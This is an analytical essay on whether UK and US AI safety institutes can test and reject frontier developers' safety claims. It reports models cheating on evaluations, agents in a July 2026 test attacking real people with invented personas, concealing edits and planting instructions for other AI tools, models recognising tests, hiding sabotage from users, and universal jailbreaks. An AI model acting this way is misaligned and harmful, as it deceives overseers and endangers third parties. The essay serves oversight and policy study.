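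Developers can make claims that tests can support, such as "a skilled team with this much access needed more than 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak", but that wording is much less attractive in a system card than "our safeguards are robust".

### Models that cheat

All of this assumes that a model's successes are genuine. In a study that NIST published in late 2025, CAISI's Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman used an AI tool to search transcripts of CAISI's past tests for cheating, which they defined as solving a task in a way that makes the measurement invalid.

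Some models found the answer somewhere they shouldn't have, such as in an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge. Others exploited weaknesses in the automatic scoring. In one set of tasks, the model was supposed to exploit a specific security flaw in a server, but some models earned the points by crashing the server with a flood of traffic.

The rates were mostly low. Models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, they did so by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and by disabling checks in 0.2%. But on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the set with the crashing servers, the rate was 4.8%. All of these figures are lower bounds. Even a 4.8% rate can account for a large share of a model's apparent successes. If a model appeared to pass a fifth of all its runs, and 4.8% of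 all its runs were false passes, nearly a quarter of its apparent successes would be false.

Cheating also makes comparisons between models unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended route is at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. NIST cites work by Scale AI, another testing organisation, in which blocking access to a website that hosted many of the test questions lowered models' performance by about 15%. NIST also warns that checking a few transcripts won't reliably catch cheating. If a model cheats in 0.3% of runs, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts has an 86% chance of seeing no cheating.

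UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, and found them in all five models it studied. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the study had 475 runs per model. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) lists rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, which would be 67 and 37 runs. These rates are much higher than CAISI's, but CAISI counted only successes, so the difference doesn't show that cheating got worse between the two studies.

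AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and they know of no cheating that this has missed. Asking the models is a poor substitute. When AISI asked, the models acknowledged that their cheating was wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The extra checking takes time that testers may not have, and it can come too late to save a result, as when cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

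In one case in the AISI study, the testers accidentally set a model an impossible task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI published this account on 21 July 2026, four days before its agents began to act against real people.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

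UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the agents had access to the open internet so that they could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

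In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented people to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages directly to real people, and planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools to pick up.

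A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was careful.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the later runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. The arithmetic above requires independent runs, so nine runs out of 43 can't be treated as a 21% rate there.

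Nobody was watching the test as it ran, but on the morning of 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started up to three days earlier.

AISI attributes much of this to its own decisions. In some runs it had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. It also hadn't told the agents what was off limits. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reproduces part of one prompt, which sets the goal of compromising several networks, and AISI's acknowledgement that it hadn't warned the agents against manipulating people or asked them to be careful around real humans. AISI had judged open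 internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. But its mistakes don't explain everything, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI correctly stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox, but this is limited reassurance because the institute itself had supplied the internet connection. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described the institute as having "accidentally attacked other companies".

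AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made the three changes it had promised, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most evaluation work. It had tightened controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify rather than grant by default. It had also introduced real-time monitoring that can block an action, and reassessed its test design on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task.

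These changes may make a model look less dangerous than it would be in practice, because a human attacker can use the whole internet while the model's access is restricted. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic while limiting what the agents can reach, but it still has to find out how far it can do both.

### Models that recognise a test

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated. AISI wanted to know whether that was an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of earlier work that the agent had been relying on, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They made as many as 16 such edits. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even though it usually said, when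 asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no information about the training and admit that the evidence is indirect.

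They also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates for Anthropic's later models were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

This may be rapid improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently in deployment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

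The number of runs also limits what the zero for Opus 5.5 can show. The 0.3% rate for Mythos 5.1 implies nearly 300 runs or more. If the researchers ran Opus 5.5 as often, a result of zero supports a true rate below about 1%. That applies only to scenarios like these, and only if the model's suspicions did not affect the result.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. They were, so its attacks may overstate what it would do to people it took to be real. The researchers still recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has identified the simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, because a model described its targets as simulated when they were real people.

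Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, staff put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Judging others' safety practices

In July, AISI, which examines other organisations' safeguards, lacked some fairly basic ones of its own. By its own account, it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber tests, where an agent could do the most damage.

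The developers had done no better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests built by an evaluation partner, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, and it later widened the search to roughly 481 million. AISI's staff seem to have had the same blind spot as the companies they examine, which is worrying in an outside check, even if it means AISI was not unusually careless.

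For a reviewer, the damage is probably limited, because a reviewer needs to produce accurate findings and can do that with an imperfect record. AISI went public a week after discovering the problem, counted its agents' actions, admitted its misjudgement and shared the transcripts with Anthropic and METR. The open connection that made the test dangerous also revealed behaviour that a more tightly controlled test might have missed.

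AISI decided for itself when to pause testing, what to repair and when to start again. The NCSC helped, but METR's independent review was still under way in late October, several weeks after most testing had resumed. Developers make decisions about their own models in much the same way, and distrust of that arrangement is one reason for having government testers. An institute would find it harder to justify overseeing itself if it had the power to refuse a model. If AISI could order a company to stop work over poor monitoring, for example, the company could reasonably ask who had inspected AISI's own monitoring.

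For now, developers also do some checking of the organisations that test their models. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements for organisations that run high-risk tests. According to the technology site Noqta, OpenAI said it would revisit network access, isolation and the conditions for stopping a test in high-risk third-party evaluations. Both companies have good reason to care what happens to a model with its filters off. But a requirement that makes a test safer can also make the model look less capable, which benefits the company that sets the requirement.

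On 12 October, less than two weeks after announcing that most of its tests could resume, UK AISI set out the practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers them as a contribution to an industry-wide effort and says it does not want to make them mandatory. Developers may well find the advice more credible because AISI has had to repair its own systems, but they could fairly object to treating it as an order before anyone outside the institute had finished checking those repairs.

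## Whether an institute can reject a developer's safety claim

People who say that an institute "rejected" a safety claim could mean three things. Its testers may have produced evidence against the claim, for example by breaking a filter that the developer called robust. Its officials may have declined to endorse the claim, in which case the developer can still release the model without their support. Or the officials may have rejected the claim in the full sense, which stops the release.

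An institute can do any of these without the others. Testers might break a filter and still think the model safe enough, because the attack took them a month and the developer would have closed a real attacker's account on the first day. Officials might also find no fault in a model but decline to endorse it because they had only a week to look.

### What the law allows

Either institute can produce evidence without a statute if it has the model and permission to attack it. To publish that evidence, it also needs the agreement of whoever controls publication. Declining to endorse a claim requires even less. But neither British nor American law requires a developer to get an institute's endorsement before selling a model, so failing to get one has no legal consequence.

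Neither AISI nor CAISI has the power to stop a developer from releasing a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI can't compel companies to share their models, and that changing this would take legislation. Without that power, AISI can hardly make its approval a condition of release. CAISI's position is much the same. Other officials have relevant powers, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but CAISI can't impose those controls itself.

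The law doesn't require a developer to hold a model back until AISI has accepted its safety claim. A developer could promise this by contract, but no published agreement contains such a promise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company itself determined that the model's safeguards were sufficient, after an internal report on them informed a recommendation by its Safety Advisory Group.

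AISI has also declined from the start to give verdicts on safety. In its 2024 statement on its approach to evaluations, it said that its tests are not comprehensive, that it does not aim to designate any system as safe, and that developers are responsible for their own release decisions. AISI endorses none of the models it tests, so the lack of an endorsement doesn't distinguish one model from another. The useful information is in whatever else AISI reports about a particular model.

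### Findings from 2024 and 2025

The institutes' first joint report, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered biology, cyber skills, software development and safeguards. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. Anthropic had released the model in October 2024, so the public had been using it for about four weeks when the report describing this weakness came out in November.

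The report on o1 followed in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. It covered biology, cyber skills and software development, but not safeguards. It could therefore support or undermine a claim about what o1 could do, but not about whether OpenAI's filters would hold. Neither report recommended for or against release.

By 2025 both companies claimed that layered safeguards kept their best models from giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and the institutes' findings led to larger changes. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities through engineering, and others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining classifiers. The work ran in repeated rounds, so AISI was able to attack at least some of the repaired versions. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws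 with a trick that hijacked the AI agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, but the product was already on sale, so the finding could not have delayed its launch.

The institutes, working with Anthropic, found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards rather than just blocking that one encoding. This is probably the biggest change either company has credited to an institute's finding. In their accounts, neither company mentions changing a launch date.

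### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cyber and biology requests and usually pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

The safety claim for Fable 5 depended heavily on those classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. It also makes a more testable prediction, that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

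AISI attacked the final launch version. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. About two days later, they had extended it to agentic work, in which the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long attack, though they were still modifying the method. AISI hadn't finished testing when Anthropic released the model.

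Whether AISI refuted the prediction depends on what "hold up" means. The classifiers let out at least one harmful answer on the first day, but after two or three days they were still preventing anyone from making the model carry out a whole attack. That is slightly short of the "several" days predicted. AISI also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the timing, because its staff were adapting their methods to a new kind of test under a tight deadline.

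Anthropic had a good deal of evidence for its claim. A public bug bounty, run on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. But participants couldn't heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The bounty also counted completed tasks, while AISI's early success was with single questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, spent five days adapting an older attack and then exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser despite the same kind of safeguards.

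Anthropic promised to keep improving Fable 5's safeguards with AISI, but released the model without waiting for AISI to finish. The government's order of 12 June interrupted the release after Amazon researchers reported another way past the safeguards. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision.

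Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, all succeeded. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests.

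CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is about as close as either institute is known to have come to endorsing a frontier developer's claim. Anthropic made the wording public in the same month that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments. Anthropic's account doesn't describe the attacks CAISI tried or how long it spent on them. The reported agreement is also only about the safeguards, not about whether Anthropic should release the model.

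CAISI's praise and AISI's report of a jailbreak can both be accurate, because specialists may break a safeguard within days even if it is stronger than any rival's.

### GPT-5.6

AISI had already broken the safeguards on the previous model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in longer agentic sessions.

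OpenAI claimed that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It conceded that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make an attacker spend considerable time and effort finding one. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. Some allowed long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which AISI had not reliably achieved with Fable 5 by the time Fable 5 was released.

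"Hours" is hard to reconcile with "considerable time and effort". OpenAI's best reply is that AISI's testers again had inside information about the policy, the monitoring and the classifiers. A criminal would have none of this information and might lose an account during the attempt. That's a fair point, but nobody can tell whether AISI's hours would become days or months for a criminal without comparing how long attackers take with and without this information.

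OpenAI's own tests don't resolve AISI's concern about attacks that OpenAI hadn't yet seen. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and the best one it found solved 10% of tasks on a hacking benchmark. After further repairs, that attack's success rate fell to zero, which shows that OpenAI can block an attack it knows about.

Before the general release on 9 July, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI had tested earlier fixes and found a way around them in each successive round. It expected that further testing would reveal similar jailbreaks. This is the clearest example of AISI declining to support a claim about a particular model, though the public account of it is OpenAI's paraphrase. OpenAI released the model and promised more testing with AISI.

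AISI's other results for GPT-5.6 were more favourable. AISI found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. When placed in the middle of work where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, the model mentioned the sabotage in its private reasoning but not to the user. AISI asked readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because the model sometimes recognised the test.

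Callahan's darker reading, in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, is that three outside testers all found the model actively concealing its behaviour. AISI did find that GPT-5.6 sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it anticipated, but also that monitors could still catch unwanted behaviour if they read the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, another of the three, found no evidence that GPT-5.6 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. One round of testing can thus produce some results that favour the developer and some that don't, and somebody has to weigh them, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6.

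The US administration delayed the release of GPT-5.6, but no known finding by an institute caused the delay. The administration later approved the model (on 26 June, according to Callahan), and Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved. OpenAI started with a limited preview and continued testing before the wider launch. AISI may well have used some of that time, but that doesn't mean its jailbreaks caused the delay.

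Forkast, a trade publication, complains of a double standard because the government disabled Fable 5 over a jailbreak but let GPT-5.6 go ahead with jailbreaks that may have been worse. AISI had cautioned against this comparison because its interim results for Fable 5 weren't comparable with its tests of other models. Still, GPT-5.6 was released even though a government institute had found a universal jailbreak in it, while Fable 5 was taken off the market over a much narrower one that Amazon found.

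### The releases since July

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, AISI contributed tests of the model's ability to hack simulated networks. Anthropic placed the model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in cyber skill. It gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, but loosened them for some work on source-code vulnerabilities. AISI's tests helped establish how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, which is relevant to whether loosening them was wise but not enough to settle the question.

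AISI had no chance to contest the claims for Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. But evidence from testing did change one of Anthropic's claims. In June the company had rated the risk of serious harm from its models' misaligned actions as "very low". In September it raised the rating to "low", citing incidents during cyber evaluations, but still released the model. AISI's July incident was among the most serious disclosed by then, so it very likely contributed to the higher rating.

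Anthropic also decides how serious an outside finding is. In tests of Mythos 5.1, an external partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, which may have been right, but an adjudicator would have decided the rating itself.

The newest of these releases came on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. A tester could check whether they are as strong by rerunning the attacks that worked, or nearly worked, on the older version. AISI tested the new models,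 but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its work among the alignment tests, which examine what a model does of its own accord and can't show whether looser filters still stop an attacker.

### A published disagreement and no known veto

AISI and Anthropic have disagreed in public at least once. Both published investigations of the July incident on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because of awareness of being tested. The answer matters for any safety claim based on that improvement. But the disagreement was only about the cause of the improvement, and it was published weeks after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

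Neither institute is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release through its findings, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before deployment.

The absence of a known veto is hard to interpret. Perhaps no model has been bad enough to stop. Developers may have fixed the worst problems early enough that nobody needed to ask for a delay. They may also have postponed launches, which outsiders wouldn't notice if no date had been announced. It's equally possible that an institute privately advised against a release and the developer went ahead. Confidentiality terms and the administration's restrictions on CAISI's reports would hide all of these outcomes. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know the launch date planned before testing began, what the institute advised, and when the developer changed its plans.

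### Testing parts of an argument

Neither institute appears to have published a verdict on a developer's complete safety case. What they have tested is parts of the argument.

The cyber safety argument for Fable 5 goes roughly as follows. The underlying model has dangerous skills, but classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to a weaker model, so Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would. Experts need several days to break the classifiers. If a universal jailbreak becomes public, Anthropic will quickly update its defences.

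AISI tested the skills of early versions of the model and how well the classifiers in the final version of the safeguards resisted jailbreaks. The skills results supported Anthropic's decision to add strong safeguards. With the safeguards off, the model completed an attack on a simulated company network that nobody was defending in 6 of 10 attempts. But AISI's published findings don't cover how fast Anthropic would react to a public jailbreak, which is the step that matters most once the classifiers fail. They also don't cover whether Opus 4.8, the baseline for the whole argument, is safe enough.

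Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a full safety case. Its argument about misalignment has eight claims, some with sub-claims. One sub-claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given Anthropic's alignment assessment. AISI's tests provide direct evidence about this. Another claim is that Anthropic's threat modelling covers the important ways things could go wrong. Running the model cannot establish this, so a reviewer would have to read the reasoning and look for a danger that Anthropic had left out.

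### What a verdict would need

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, published in 2024 by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, including AISI staff, sets out in some detail what a complete safety case might look like. It covers the simplest kind of claim, that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyber-attacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model, picks test tasks that stand in for each, explains why the test conditions are demanding enough, and reports the results. If the model fails the tasks and every step of the argument is sound, the model can't cause serious harm this way, whether or not its filters work. This argument does not work for a model like Mythos 5, which passes many such tests.

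For a capable model, the developer has to argue from its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, again including AISI staff, describes an imaginary developer doing this. The developer hires experts to break the safeguards and measures how much effort that takes. It then estimates how many malicious people would make that effort and how much harm they would do with the model's help. It keeps updating the estimate after release so it can react if the risk rises.

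As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would like to use a model for a serious attack. A hundred of them would spend a day trying to break its safeguards, and ten would spend a week. Of those who succeed, one in 50 carries out an attack they couldn't have managed without the model. If a jailbreak takes a day to find, the expected number of extra attacks is 100/50, or 2. If it takes a week, the number is 10/50, or 0.2. But if someone posts the jailbreak online and all 1,000 use it before the developer reacts, the number is 20. How quickly the developer reacts can therefore matter more than how strong its filters are.

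AISI's measurements would fit into a calculation like this, but somebody still has to decide whether 0.2 extra attacks is acceptable. That acceptance standard can't be "no jailbreaks", because every system AISI has tested would fail. It could instead set a minimum amount of expert effort needed to jailbreak a model. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in that effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. The standard would also have to specify the testers' skill and access, because otherwise a developer could pass by telling the testers less.

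A standard would also have to specify the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the test doesn't predict how the model will behave in the real world. Other scenarios, or another definition of severe harm, could give a very different rate. The same model might therefore pass or fail a limit on the rate of harmful behaviour, depending on whose scenarios were used.

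After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft system for scoring a jailbreak's severity. The criteria are how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would probably score high on the range of attacks, since they were universal, and lower on how easily others could find them, since AISI had inside information. Under the draft, the scores help decide how urgently a developer should respond. An adjudicator would also need a score at which a developer must withhold a model, which the draft doesn't set.

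A verdict also needs a rule about whether the developer must prove its safety claim or the tester must disprove it. The same interim results from AISI on Fable 5 lead to opposite verdicts under the two rules. If the developer has to prove its claim, the model wasn't ready on 9 June, because a test of a crucial step was unfinished and the classifiers had already let some harmful answers through. But if the tester has to disprove the claim, the model was ready, because AISI hadn't reliably made it complete a long attack.

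The burden of proof also affects how developers behave before the test. A developer that has to prove its safety claim wants testers to have enough time and access to confirm it, while one that can release unless someone disproves the claim has less reason to offer a long test. Although frontier developers publish a lot of evidence, in practice they are much closer to the second position because they decide when the evidence is enough.

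Even if the law allowed binding verdicts, the science may not be ready for them. AISI's researchers have called their example safety cases templates and sketches, and wrote them about hypothetical developers. In one, *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues consider an AI agent that might try to leak a company's data. The argument holds only if the testers have drawn out the agent's full ability to leak data, and if the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test. AISI's July incident, in which its agents behaved in ways its staff had not planned for, shows how hard the second condition is to meet.

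### When developers follow the advice

There is a reasonable argument that focusing on legal power misses how the institutes work. If AISI breaks a prototype and OpenAI repairs it, the version that AISI broke never reaches customers, so AISI has in effect rejected it. Binding regulators also spend much of their time getting companies to fix products and comparatively little banning them. An institute that gets fixes within days, without hearings or appeals, may even prevent more harm than one with a veto that it is reluctant to use. Supporters can point to Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards in 2025, or to OpenAI's work on each of the jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6.

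The developer still chooses which advice to follow. OpenAI blocked the specific jailbreaks, which was the part of the finding it could deal with before launch, but it didn't wait until AISI stopped finding new ones. That may have been sensible, since AISI might never have stopped, but OpenAI made that choice based on its own view of acceptable risk. Anthropic likewise decided to put Fable 5 on sale while AISI was still attacking it.

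The argument from influence also relies on cases where the advice was fairly easy to follow. A developer wants to know about a jailbreak that it can fix in a day, and would probably pay for the information. Advice is harder to follow when the developer can fix the problem only by retraining the model or postponing a launch for months, with a competitor about to release its own. A regulator with a veto can insist on the delay even if the company thinks the finding is wrong. An institute can explain its reasons, ask other officials to intervene or, if its agreements allow, publish. No known case shows a developer accepting a delay of that kind on an institute's advice alone, so it's still unclear how much influence the advice has when it is hard to follow.

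## What leverage voluntary access leaves

A developer breaks no law by refusing to hand over a model or by ignoring an institute's finding. The institute's leverage therefore depends on what else the developer could lose by doing so.

A developer that refuses access loses some expert testing and perhaps suffers some embarrassment. If it grants access but ignores a finding, it may lose nothing unless the flaw later causes trouble or outsiders learn that the company knew. Suppose, for example, that a repair would delay a launch and cost $20 million, while news of an ignored warning would cost $100 million in lost business. Leaving aside the harm from the flaw itself, a company that cares only about money will make the repair if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. An institute keeps that chance low if it holds every finding confidential, and raises it close to 100% if it routinely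 publishes them.

### Expertise and secret knowledge

The most obvious thing developers want from an institute is skilled people to attack their products. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May, reports that AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix what it finds and "actually strengthen their system with us".

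Companies can hire such people themselves and easily beat the salaries at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which stop at £145,000 a year for most staff. But they can't get the view AISI has of their competitors' unreleased products. AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. Its testers can also apply skills they learned breaking one company's filters to another's.

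This gives developers a good reason to let AISI in, but less reason to act on a finding they dislike. Once a company has the report, it has the benefit, and the institute can only withhold future help. Developers can also turn to other reviewers. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to MPs, explains that Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents so it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to The Star, AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. METR was studying a different question, so the comparison isn't exact, but a private reviewer may sometimes get more access than a government one.

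Classified knowledge is harder to replace. AISI recruits partly from the British intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, which handles signals intelligence. CAISI can draw on other agencies' secrets through TRAINS. But most of those secrets belong to the other agencies, which a developer can approach directly. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, to develop a filter for questions about nuclear weapons. No public case shows either institute using secret knowledge to gain access to a model or get a problem fixed, though any such case may well be secret.

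### Reputation and the power to publish

In May 2024, a committee of British MPs suggested using developers' reputations as leverage. Its statement in WiredGov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries* calls on the next government to name any developer that doesn't submit its models for testing before deployment.

Shaming a developer for withholding a model works poorly if the government that runs the institute won't join in, as a case from autumn 2026 suggests. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But the British government did not criticise the company, and there is no sign that customers left.

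MPs were more willing to press developers in public. On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee publicly questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they work with AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, later asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December on the grounds that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic was willing to refuse a parliamentary committee in writing, so the prospect of embarrassment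 evidently gives only limited leverage.

Developers that grant access can also be rewarded with a better reputation. When Anthropic announced in April that it would not release Mythos to the public because of the model's hacking ability, a sceptic could have dismissed this as marketing. Six days later, AISI published its own findings, which security experts cited widely. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Such confirmation is valuable to a developer, and it carries more weight from a government than from a firm the developer has hired.

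Publication is the strongest tool an institute can use on its own. After AISI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic investigated its model's behaviour in detail and released its assessment. A private memo might have led to the same investigation, but the company would have had less need to explain itself publicly. CAISI has had much less of this leverage since June, when the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

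If a developer can respond to publication by withholding its next model, a threat to publish is believable only when the institute would rather lose access than stay silent. AISI might well accept that loss to report that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would be less likely to do so to report a mediocre filter, and developers presumably know this.

### Contracts, law and stronger agencies

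Governments are also customers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and CAISI is linked to civilian purchasing through its partnership with the General Services Administration. In early 2026 the administration showed it would use its spending against a developer when it told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though that dispute was over military use, not testing. No contract is publicly known to require a developer to give CAISI a model, and no developer is known to have fixed a fault because a CAISI finding threatened a sale.

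In Britain, the government also depends partly on the developers. On 12 October, the minister for AI told Parliament that the government plans to use frontier AI to strengthen its cyber defences (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government is badly placed to threaten a boycott if it needs the best models to protect its own networks.

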